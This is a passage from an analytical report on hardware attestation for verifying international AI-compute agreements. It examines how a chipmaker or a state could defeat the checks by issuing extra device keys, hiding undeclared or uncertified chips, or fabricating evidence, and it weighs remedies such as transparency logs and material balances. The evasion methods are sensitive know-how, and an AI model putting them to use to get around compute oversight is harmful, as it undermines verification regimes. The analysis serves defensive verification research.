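A weakness planted by the chipmaker could look like a mistake, and an outsider would have great difficulty proving it was deliberate. The survey of cryptography and AI describes the ÆPIC Leak, in which some processors failed to clear part of an internal register. Attackers who could only run software on the machine could extract secrets and forge attestations. There is no need to suspect intent in that case, because such errors are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during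 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

Several proposals would take some of this power from the chipmaker. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier produce reference values together, by emulating a compliant boot on hardware that keeps each side's data confidential. They also think it may be possible to revoke the chipmaker's authority over firmware and give it to the verifier. The verifier might then approve firmware that leaks the prover's data, so requiring signatures from both sides seems safer. Baker and colleagues also propose challenges at random times, with short response deadlines, to establish that firmware stays in place between checks.

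*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a device with two security processors built to the same specification, one from each rival bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. A false report would then require both blocs to cooperate. The design needs a tamper-resistant enclosure that both sides trust, and Aarne and Petrie expect such physical defences to be harder to verify than the processors' logic.

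These protections are still being researched, and the chips already in data centres lack them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The main alternative for existing chips is to physically inspect the silicon of a sample.

### The comparison with a live service

Most of this doesn't count against offline checking in particular, because NVIDIA's live service relies on the same root and reference values. If NVIDIA issued an extra device key or designed a chip to misreport, asking the live service for a verdict wouldn't reveal it.

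Adding a second company to the live check doesn't necessarily reduce reliance on NVIDIA. When Intel's combined check of the processor and GPU uses NRAS, NVIDIA's remote attestation service, Intel includes NVIDIA's signed verdict in its own result, so the statement about the GPU still depends on NVIDIA alone.

A live service could protect against outsiders better than stored data can. An honest chipmaker could compare each certificate with its production records and reject any that matched no manufactured chip. This would catch forgeries by a thief who had stolen a provisioning key or a factory employee who had misused one. NVIDIA doesn't describe its service as doing this, but it could. A verifier with only stored certificates can't make this check, but it could get most of the same benefit by also storing a list of manufactured chips.

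So an offline check is no worse than a live one against a dishonest chipmaker, but somewhat worse against a thief whom an honest chipmaker could catch. Being no worse is a weak recommendation, though, because neither check establishes the premises behind the certificate chain. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) describes a different offline scheme, in which people sign documents with keys kept in their devices' hardware. The scheme needs no certificate authority to vouch for its users' keys, but the paper acknowledges that this only moves the trust to the hardware manufacturer.

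### Reputation and state compulsion

A more serious objection is that NVIDIA has too much to lose. If customers learned that it had certified fake chips or built chips that misreport, they could sue, cancel orders and turn to competitors. Let $L$ be the company's loss if the deception comes to light, $p$ the probability that it does, and $B$ the benefit from deceiving. A company that cares only about money refrains when

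$$pL > B.$$

A bank has good reason to trust NVIDIA, because the company would lose an enormous amount ($L$) if it were caught helping a customer fake an attestation, and in ordinary business it would gain almost nothing ($B$) by doing so.

A government can add a penalty $F$ for refusing, which gives the company a reason to comply whenever $B + F > pL$. The government can also lower $p$ by keeping the order secret. The indistinguishability argument implies that the verifier's own check doesn't raise $p$, so exposure would have to come from a leak, an inspection or espionage. Liability is probably a weaker deterrent too, because a foreign government would have to prove the deception and then win a case against a company that had followed its own government's orders.

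On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed mature technology in NVIDIA's chips for tracking and remote shutdown. It cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data and demanded an explanation with supporting documents.

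China summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. American legislators had also proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling. The Independent's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* reported that NVIDIA denied its chips have backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control" them.

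NVIDIA followed with a longer denial in English and Chinese. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that hidden controls would undermine trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption project with built-in access, which industry strongly opposed. NVIDIA had a lot at stake, since its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher without the halt in H20 sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

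These statements are evidence that NVIDIA sees hidden controls as a threat to its business and will resist them in public, but a state verifier needs more assurance than they give. The dispute was about American control over chips in China, so it concerned the danger to the prover when the chipmaker is subject to the verifier's government. NVIDIA's denial could be entirely true even if an extra device key or a copy of a key existed, because either would exist outside the chip and give nobody remote control of it. China also could not have used attestation to settle even the narrower question of hidden controls, because the results would have come from the hardware under suspicion.

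We also can't infer much about a secret order from public resistance. The Clipper Chip provoked opposition because the industry knew about it. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, that people have suspected the National Security Agency of deliberately weakening. In cases like these, a backlash can begin only after someone notices the weakness.

The US government has considerable leverage over NVIDIA. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reported that when the Trump administration allowed the company to sell the more powerful H200 to China, it required a 25% share of the revenue and had the Commerce Department review the buyers. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes a congressional summary of testimony by NVIDIA's top lawyer. According to that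 summary, NVIDIA collected comments from Alibaba and ByteDance on the proposed conditions and passed their position to American agencies. NVIDIA therefore doesn't simply act for the US government, but it still needs the government's permission to serve its Chinese customers and could face a large $F$. Neither report suggests that the government has asked for false certificates.

NVIDIA may also gain less from good conduct than the objection assumes. In August 2026 the company told regulators that it had sold few of these chips to China because the Chinese government restricted their sale, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*. Beijing may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chipmakers. But if NVIDIA loses the Chinese market anyway, the threat of losing it no longer restrains the company.

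Reputation also deters some kinds of deception better than others. A rigged circuit in every H100 would be present in millions of chips, where any well-equipped laboratory might find it, and its discovery would alarm every customer. Extra device keys would be easier to hide, since a thousand of them fit on a memory stick. An intelligence agency might need only one person with access to a provisioning authority to get them, and NVIDIA's management might never know.

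## Valid keys issued without a genuine chip

The forger in the indistinguishability argument needed only an ordinary computer and a provisioning authority's secret key. Anyone can get a computer, so protection against extra device keys depends on how many signing keys can produce them, who can use those signing keys, and whether anyone would notice.

### Who can sign

Anyone who holds a secret key above the device key in the certificate chain can use it to certify an extra device key, though this takes more steps with the higher keys. NVIDIA describes three levels of signing key for the TPM in its switch tray.

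| Signing key | Where it is | Steps to an extra device key | What a verifier loses by rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, the root | A central service inside NVIDIA | Certify a new L2, use that to certify a new L3, then sign the device certificate | Every product under that root |
| L2, one device family | NVIDIA's headquarters | Certify a new L3, then sign the device certificate | Every device in the family |
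| L3, a provisioning authority | Several for each manufacturing facility | Sign the device certificate | Every device that this authority certified |

NVIDIA's published list for the VR NVL switch tray has six authorities, four of them at L3, so any one of at least six secret keys could produce a chain that passes the offline check.

Certificate issuers often keep the root key on a machine with no network connection and use it only to certify an intermediate authority. This makes the root key hard to steal, but the factory can certify devices without it. An L3 authority signs a certificate for every unit on the production line, so its key has to be available whenever the line runs. Some people and factory equipment therefore have access to that key.

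A verifier can reduce the number of keys it has to trust from six to four by storing the published L3 certificates and refusing any other L3 authority. Someone with the root or L2 key could then no longer secretly create a new authority that the verifier would accept. The four listed authorities could still sign certificates for things that aren't chips.

A forger doesn't need a copy of an L3 key if the authority will sign a false request. In the Open Compute Project's draft specification for certifying device keys, the issuer first has to establish trust in the device's key pair, and the device can send it a certificate signing request for this purpose. Such a request normally contains a signature made with the new secret key, which proves that the sender has the key. A laptop can also send such a request, so the authority has to rely on the factory's equipment and procedures for assurance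 that the request came from a chip.

### Choice, compulsion and theft

NVIDIA's management could issue extra keys, a government could order the company to do it, or someone could misuse a signing key without the company's knowledge. The verifier would see the same certificates in each case, but different people could prevent or expose the deception.

If management decides to issue extra certificates, it can make them match the company's records, because the company controls those records. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a system for testing AI models on secret questions inside a protected H100. Its guarantees hold only if the hardware manufacturer and the company running the machine don't collude. A Chinese verifier checking an American data centre can't rely on that, because the same government could pressure both companies.

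Trask and colleagues also argue that a cloud operator cannot use the manufacturer's closed firmware to target a particular victim, because every user of the hardware gets the same firmware. That safeguard does not apply to extra device keys, because the chipmaker can make 500 of them for one data centre without any other customer seeing them.

Several governments might be able to force someone to issue a key. NVIDIA keeps the L2 authority for its TPMs at its headquarters in California, under US jurisdiction. But other companies manufacture NVIDIA's products, and much of that manufacturing takes place in Asia. A government with a provisioning facility on its territory might be able to pressure the facility's operators without involving NVIDIA's management.

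Theft requires the fewest participants. Bellemare warns that a single malicious employee can compromise a component that ends up in many products. The risk also grows with the number of signing keys. If there are $n$ provisioning keys and each has an independent chance $q$ of misuse in a year, the chance that someone misuses at least one is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With an illustrative 1% chance for each key, the combined chance is 4% for the four L3 authorities on the VR NVL list and 18% for 20 keys. The calculation excludes the root key, so better protection for the root wouldn't change these figures.

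Proposals for AI verification have paid more attention to keys stolen from chips than to stolen provisioning keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats extraction of a chip's private key as the main security issue in proving a chip's location, since another device could then impersonate the chip. A stolen provisioning key does more damage, because the thief can create as many new identities as needed without access to a chip.

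An honest chipmaker that discovers the theft can revoke the false certificates one by one if it can identify them. Otherwise, the safe course is to revoke the provisioning authority, which also makes every genuine chip that the authority certified fail verification. NVIDIA could not easily replace the device certificates on its ConnectX-9 network adapters, because the factory stores them in write-protected memory.

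### 10,000 identities and 9,500 chips

Suppose a prover declares 10,000 H100s, each with its own device key. Genuine chips hold 9,500 of the keys. The other 500 were issued without a genuine chip and are stored on an ordinary server, which signs whatever nonce the verifier sends. The verifier challenges all 10,000 keys, and they all pass.

With $N$ declared identities and $E$ extra keys, the verifier counts $N$ chips when there are only $N - E$. As a share of the declared number, the error is

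$$\frac{E}{N} = \frac{500}{10{,}000} = 5\%.$$

Every estimate of computing capacity based on the count has the same error. Random or more frequent challenges wouldn't correct it, because the server can answer every time.

A cheating prover may exaggerate its capacity so that false identities can stand in for genuine chips it has moved elsewhere. Suppose the verifier knows from export records that the prover bought 10,000 H100s. If the prover declared 9,500, the verifier would ask about the rest. With 500 extra keys, the prover can declare all 10,000 and use the missing chips to train a forbidden model in another building. If the export records include serial numbers, the chipmaker can put those of the missing chips into the extra certificates. Over 90 days, 500 chips provide 1.08 million GPU-hours, as much as all 10,000 would provide in four and a half days.

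Extra keys would also defeat one method of checking what the chips did. Baker and colleagues describe "compute accounting", in which chips sign records of their work and the verifier compares the total with what the known number of chips could have done. If a prover leaves out some work, the total should be too low. But the server with the 500 extra keys could sign records of harmless work that no chip did, raising the total to what 10,000 chips could have done.

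Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of thousands of chips over several months, so 500 hidden chips would fall below their threshold. But a forger could make 5,000 extra keys almost as easily. A larger number makes it more likely that other evidence, such as the data centre's electricity use, won't match the declaration.

A prover could also benefit without hiding any chips. If an agreement required both sides to retire 5% of their declared chips, the prover could retire the 500 extra keys and lose no computing power, unless someone asked to see the scrapped hardware. If the agreement allowed 20% of declared chips to train large models, the extra keys would raise the prover's allowance from 1,900 chips to 2,000.

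### False evidence against a prover

A chipmaker subject to the verifier's government can use its power to issue valid keys to fabricate evidence of a violation. Suppose the United States accuses China of running undeclared H100s. With NVIDIA's help, it could create an H100 identity that belongs to no chip, sign an attestation showing forbidden firmware, and give the file to the other parties to the agreement. Their offline checks would confirm that a certified H100 key had signed it.

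China couldn't refute the charge by producing the chip, because the chip doesn't exist. The attestation doesn't show where a chip is, so the accuser would need other evidence to connect the attestation to China, such as a network address or an informant. Governments that already suspected China might not require much evidence.

Alternatively, the chipmaker could certify a second key for a chip that China had declared, and use it to sign an attestation listing forbidden firmware. This is riskier for the chipmaker, because China could have the real chip answer a challenge in front of neutral observers and show its certificate. The same chip would then have two certificates with different public keys. NVIDIA would have to explain this, and might say that the factory had provisioned the chip twice after a fault.

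### DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder issued false certificates through DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites. Browsers check a website much as a verifier checks a chip, by following a chain of certificates to a root they already trust. The main account is *Black Tulip* (2012), by Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated the case.

The intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June and reached the network segment with the certificate servers on 1 July. After several failed attempts, the intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing its keys, but this didn't stop the intruder, who controlled the servers that sent it requests. Staff had to activate each key with a smartcard, and for most keys DigiNotar had no records of when they did. Some keys must have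 been active, since the servers were automatically signing revocation lists.

On 19 July, an automatic test that had been out of order resumed comparing the certificates DigiNotar had issued with its office records, and found a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked batches of 128, 129 and 75 certificates that month, according to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*. These 332 did not include a certificate for all of Google's websites. An external auditor also missed that certificate, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center's timeline of the case. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticised DigiNotar for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities about the attack.

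The public found out when a Gmail user posted on a Google support forum on 28 August that his Chrome browser was blocking Google's website. Chrome had a check for Google certificates beyond the standard check of the chain, and the false certificate failed it. By then, someone had been using the certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

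Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that its list was incomplete. The intruder had tampered with logs on the certificate servers, so a log without suspicious entries didn't prove that no false certificates had been issued. Investigators also found serial numbers that matched no official record. They couldn't rule out further false certificates that looked the same as genuine ones, so no certificate from the affected authorities was reliable. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

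Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims because their browsers had contacted DigiNotar's server to check whether the Google certificate was still valid, and the server had logged the requests. Offline checks would have left no such record.

Google owned the name on DigiNotar's false certificate and had programmed its browser to recognize the certificates it really used. DigiNotar's victims also had an interest in exposing the fraud. An invented chip has no owner to notice an impostor. The chipmaker knows that the chip doesn't exist, but it may have issued the key itself. The prover may know too, but it listed the false chip in its own declaration and will keep quiet if it benefits from the extra key.

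Dropping DigiNotar was also easier than dropping a chipmaker would be. Browser makers could stop trusting the company, and websites could buy certificates elsewhere. A verifier that rejected NVIDIA's root could no longer use attestation to check the external security parts in NVIDIA's switch trays, because NVIDIA supports no other certificates for them.

### A public log of every certificate

Certificate Transparency addresses false website certificates by putting every certificate in a public log from which nobody can delete entries unnoticed. According to the Certificate Transparency project, browsers such as Chrome and Safari help enforce the system, and website owners can subscribe to alerts about new certificates for their sites. A chipmaker could log its device certificates in the same way.

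Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify a log based on a tree of fingerprints. With a hash function $H$, the fingerprint of an entry $d$ is $H(0 \,\|\, d)$, and two neighbouring fingerprints $a$ and $b$ combine into $H(1 \,\|\, a \,\|\, b)$. The log operator keeps combining pairs until one fingerprint $r$ remains for the whole log. In a log with four entries, let $a, b, c, e$ be their fingerprints and let $f = H(1 \,\|\, c \,\|\, e)$. To prove that the first entry is in the log, the operator supplies only $b$ and $f$, and the verifier checks that

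$$H\big(1 \,\|\, H(1 \,\|\, a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, f\big) = r.$$

For a log with $n$ entries, this proof needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ fingerprints. For 4 million chips, that is 22 fingerprints, or 704 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

This works offline because the verifier stores a recent value of $r$, signed by the log operator, and the prover sends the short proof along with the chip's certificate. The verifier rejects any certificate without a valid proof. An extra device key would then be useless unless someone entered its certificate in the log, where everyone could see it.

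The log operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency*, the original specification, called the logs "untrusted", but the second version, by Laurie and colleagues, says verifiers have to treat each log as a trusted third party because of this danger. Two governments could check for it by comparing their values of $r$, since different values for the same number of entries would show that they had seen different versions.

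Tillitis, a small Swedish manufacturer, already logs each TKey it makes, a USB device that holds keys. Cardell Widerkrantz, one of its developers, explains that the company signs and publishes a statement with each device's serial number, public key and firmware fingerprint. A change to the company's software by mchack-work (2025) added a public log called Sigsum. Tillitis' *tkey-verification* describes how staff now submit a signed request to the log for each device during provisioning and publish the resulting proof. NVIDIA doesn't appear to do anything similar. The home page of its device identity service lists certificates, policies and a way to report problems, but no log of individual devices.

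### Logged keys without chips

A log works best against someone who steals the signing key. Möller, who works on Sigsum, writes that Sigsum can't stop an attacker from misusing a key, but is meant to detect the misuse and may deter it. An honest chipmaker that checked new log entries against its production records would find the thief's certificates, and would then have the same role as Google in 2011.

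A prover such as China could monitor the log for entries about its own chips. If the chipmaker certified a second key for one of China's declared H100s, China would see two entries for that chip and could protest before anyone used the second key against it.

If a chipmaker issues extra keys for invented chips, the log is mainly useful as a count of the certificates issued. Suppose NVIDIA has made 4,000,000 H100s and the log has 4,000,500 H100 entries. Someone who knew both figures would ask about the difference, but the production figure isn't in the log and would have to come from NVIDIA or from people who had counted the chips. The difference could also have an innocent cause. If 1% of chips failed a final test after receiving their certificates, the log would contain 40,000 entries with no working chip behind them, and 500 more would be hard to spot.

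Dates in the log would make it riskier for a chipmaker to add certificates late. If 500 new H100 certificates appeared two years after the last H100 left the factory, a verifier could demand an explanation or refuse them. The chipmaker could avoid this by logging certificates for extra keys during normal production and saving the keys for later.

The log can't show that a key is in a chip, because the entry for an extra device key looks like any other. Laurie and colleagues state that logs don't prevent false certificates but let interested parties, particularly those named in the certificates, detect them. But a certificate for an invented chip names nobody who could object to it.

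Tillitis's customers don't have this problem because they plug the TKey into their own computers, whereas a verifier on another continent doesn't know which device is answering. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* mentions recent work that ties attestation to evidence that the machine is a specific registered one in a secured data centre. Between rival states, someone other than the prover and the chipmaker would have to vouch for that evidence. To do so, they would need to challenge the chip on site or have watched the factory issue its key.

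## Certified chips that are never declared

A prover can make the verifier count too few chips by leaving some out of its declaration. This is easier than using extra device keys to make the verifier count too many. Suppose the prover owns 12,000 H100s, declares 10,000, and keeps the other 2,000 in a building the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier sends out 10,000 nonces and gets 10,000 valid answers, all from genuine chips that hold their own keys. Nobody has forged anything, and the chipmaker may not have been involved.

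### Why valid answers can't show that a list is complete

A certificate and a fresh signature are evidence that one particular chip exists. They are not evidence that no other chips exist, however many of them the verifier collects. Let $D$ be the set of declared chips and $H$ the set of hidden ones. The verifier challenges only chips in $D$, so everything it receives, $T(D)$, is independent of $H$. For any decision rule $R$ and any set $h$ of hidden chips,

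$$\Pr[R(T(D)) = \text{accept} \mid H = \varnothing] = \Pr[R(T(D)) = \text{accept} \mid H = h].$$

A rule that accepts an honest prover will accept a prover with 2,000 or 200,000 hidden chips just as often.

A hidden chip doesn't need its certificate either, because a GPU can train a model without providing an attestation. The chipmaker could revoke the certificates of all 2,000 hidden chips, and the chips would keep computing. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence wouldn't find them unless the prover had installed its agent.

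Baker and colleagues treat detecting undeclared chips as a separate task. Besides checking that declared computing follows the rules, states have to establish that nobody is hiding data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

### Missing certificates and uncertified silicon

Suppose the verifier had a complete list of all H100 certificates, perhaps from a public log. It could cross off every declared chip and ask about the rest. As an invented example, there might be 4,000,000 certificates, with 2,400,000 in one state's declaration and 900,000 in the other's. Another 500,000 might belong to confirmed owners in third countries, and 100,000 to scrapped chips. That would leave 100,000 certificates unexplained.

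The list doesn't show who has those chips. Either state could be hiding them, or a company outside the agreement could own them. Some of the certificates may also be for extra device keys with no chip. The verifier would need to find out who bought each chip.

Even a complete list omits chips that never received a certificate. A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A die removed before provisioning has the same circuits as any other H100 but no certificate.

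Such a die would still need packaging, memory and firmware, and the normal firmware might not start without a device key. But NVIDIA signs the firmware and could produce a version that runs without one. Uncertified silicon would therefore be much more useful to a state that had the chipmaker's help than to a thief at the foundry.

The chipmaker could explain a missing die by recording it as faulty. It could also keep dies with minor faults, since a GPU with a few circuits switched off can still train models.

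| Hidden chip | Offline check | Complete certificate list | Honest sales records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, bought directly by the prover | No trace | Unexplained certificate | Lead to the prover |
| Certified, bought through a front company | No trace | Unexplained certificate, unless the front company declares it | Lead to the front company |
| Never certified, recorded as scrap | No trace | No trace | No trace |

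### Relying on the chipmaker's books

The chipmaker knows how many wafers it ordered, how many dies passed their tests and where it shipped the finished products. American investigators already use such records. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the Commerce Department asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a data-centre company. Officials suspected that Megaspeed was helping to divert restricted chips to China. NVIDIA stopped selling to it the following month. By 16 November 2026 the authorities had disclosed no charges.

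Press reports on Megaspeed compare the number of GPUs it imported with the number catalogued at its sites, as a state verifier would have to. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, cites reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs by November 2025. NVIDIA had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

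Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, the company said reviews by NVIDIA and by American and Malaysian authorities had found no evidence of illicit transfers. It has hired an American law firm to lead a full count of its GPUs. The missing equipment could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody counted. But a verifier with 86,000 valid attestations could not have detected the gap without comparing that number with the import figure.

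A verifier that uses sales and production records has to believe that the chipmaker recorded every chip, named the right buyer and hasn't altered the files since. A chipmaker that answers to the prover's government can leave 2,000 chips out of its books, and one that answers to the verifier's government can invent a sale. The United States could then claim that China had bought 12,000 chips when it had bought only 10,000, and China would have no way to prove that it wasn't hiding the other 2,000.

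Both kinds of falsification would be harder if the seller and buyer signed a receipt at each delivery, listing the chips' serial numbers, and deposited a copy with a neutral body. Receipts wouldn't help if both wanted to conceal the sale.

### A material balance for chips

A verifier can test the chipmaker's production figures with a material balance, which compares what went into a process with what came out. The figures here are illustrative. A foundry processes $W = 1{,}000$ wafers, each with room for $d = 60$ candidate chips. The yield, the share of candidates that work, is $y = 70\%$. The expected output is

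$$N = W d y = 1{,}000 \times 60 \times 0.70 = 42{,}000.$$

If the chipmaker has issued 42,000 certificates, the numbers match. But the verifier knows the yield only roughly, since it varies between wafers and companies keep it confidential. An uncertainty of 3 percentage points gives

$$\Delta N = W d \, \Delta y = 60{,}000 \times 0.03 = 1{,}800,$$

so the true output could be anywhere from 40,200 to 43,800. A chipmaker that achieved 73% and reported 70% would have 1,800 working chips outside its books. To the verifier, the report would look normal.

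More production doesn't necessarily average the error away. A hundred such batches yield 4.2 million chips. If the errors in the batches are independent, the total uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of batches:

$$1{,}800 \times \sqrt{100} = 18{,}000.$$

If every batch is off in the same direction, the total is 180,000. A chipmaker that deliberately understates its yield would produce errors in the same direction, so a verifier should plan for this larger figure.

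The verifier could avoid estimating the yield if the foundry kept its rejects. In the example, 60,000 candidates should become 42,000 certified chips and 18,000 faulty dies. To hide 1,800 working chips, someone would have to put 1,800 other pieces of silicon in the scrap. Inspectors could count the scrap and examine a sample, though they might need the chipmaker's test equipment to tell whether a die was faulty.

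Suppliers' records are another way to check for undeclared chips. The common 80-gigabyte H100 has five working stacks of fast memory, which other companies make, so 42,000 chips require 210,000 stacks. If the memory makers had shipped 219,000, the extra 9,000 would be enough for 1,800 more chips. This figure is uncertain because some stacks fail during assembly, but to hide extra chips from this check, the chipmaker would have to get the memory makers to falsify their records too.

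### Unaccounted-for material in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, uses the same kind of calculation. It calls the remainder "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\mathrm{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE.$$

Here $PB$ is the stock at the beginning of a period, $X$ is what arrived, $Y$ is what left, and $PE$ is the stock counted in a physical inventory at the end. For Megaspeed, with no stock at the start and no recorded departures, the reported figures give $136{,}000 - 86{,}000 = 50{,}000$.

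A positive MUF (material unaccounted for) doesn't prove theft, because plutonium can remain in pipes and every measurement has some error. Inspectors consider whether the MUF is larger than those causes would explain. At a large plant, ordinary error can hide a dangerous amount. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", meaning it can't rule out someone making a bomb from that much. If a plant handled 8,000 kg a year with an error of 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore uses cameras and seals as well as accounts.

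Finished chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution because inspectors can count them. The uncertainty about yield applies only before chips receive serial numbers. An AI agreement would still need its own significant quantity, based on how many chips a forbidden project requires. If the limit were a few thousand chips, the 1,800 from one batch might be tolerable, but 180,000 would not be.

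### What is known about diversion

Court cases provide the firmest evidence that large numbers of certified chips can disappear after sale, although many of the charges remain unproven. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China.

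One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant.

The indictment says the contractor helped stage dummy servers for an American inspector after the real ones had gone. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that workers used hair dryers to remove serial-number labels from the real servers and put them on the dummies. Attestation would have helped because an empty case can't sign a nonce, although someone could have connected it to a real server elsewhere to sign for it. A failed challenge would have shown the inspector that servers were missing, but not where they were.

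Other cases are smaller but still involve many chips. The US Department of Justice announced charges against the owner of a technology company who allegedly used false paperwork to send servers to China through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). In Singapore, prosecutors have brought charges over 917 servers that two companies bought in 41 transactions (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

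Customs figures suggest a larger flow of smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But countries can also classify or value the same goods differently, so the gap isn't a direct measure of smuggling.

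Searches for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and said its findings almost certainly understated the total.

There are only modelled estimates of the total. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power smuggled through 2025 was equal to 660,000 H100s (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI allowed for detection rates from 10% to 80%.

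An agreement signed now would start with that uncertainty about China's stock. To comply, the Chinese government would have to declare chips that reached its companies in breach of American law, so the agreement would probably need a promise not to prosecute their owners. The smugglers in these cases also had to hide the destination from NVIDIA, which says it provides no support for diverted systems. A state with the chipmaker's cooperation would not need the front companies and false labels.

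### Proposals for finding hidden chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips, whereas a secret site may be hard to find and developers may be able to spread a training run across many sites. States would first count the chips through declarations and inspections, or by monitoring fabrication plants, and then keep the counted chips under observation. Relatively small sites might need monitoring too, because groups of as few as 5,000 chips could contribute to a larger run.

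Monitoring at the foundry is the most direct protection against uncertified silicon. An observer who counts the wafers and all the dies cut from them doesn't have to accept the chipmaker's yield figure. But foundries guard their methods, and TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's AI chips in Taiwan, so the two governments would need another party's consent. The observer also can't count chips that left before monitoring began.

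A chip registry would record each chip's owner and every later sale. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on purchase records for this. It argues that even classified government programmes will probably have obtained their chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for chips bought on the market, but less so if the chipmaker supplied the programme and kept the sale off its books.

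Registries of chip use record what declared chips have been computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that operators could probably fake a registry that contains little detail. Even an accurate registry would omit work done on undeclared chips.

Governments have begun to track chip shipments because of export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of NVIDIA chips. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of or through Malaysia. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's local subsidiary needed no permit to bring chips in. In November 2026, the trade ministry was still working with customs officers to find out whether any had left.

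Permits also depend on senders declaring their goods honestly. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers with AI chips worth about $13 million in June 2026. The sender had declared them as ordinary computer components.

Other methods detect the data centre and don't rely on the chipmaker. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes using satellite images and electricity data, which states may share more readily than other intelligence. These methods work best for large sites. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, a load that a power company would notice. The 1,800 chips from the production example need only 1.26 megawatts and could share a building with ordinary servers.

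Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, all of which could reveal uncertified chips as well as undeclared ones. States could use these methods without waiting for new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Intelligence findings are also hard for third parties to check, so a government that learned of a hidden site from a spy might be unable to convince the other parties without exposing its source.

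## Copies of device keys kept by the manufacturer

A prover with copies of the device keys could deceive the verifier even if it declared every chip it owns and provided one genuine certificate for each. An attestation that a server signs with a copied key looks the same as one signed by the chip. Whether the manufacturer can copy the keys depends on how it creates them.

### Two ways to create a device key

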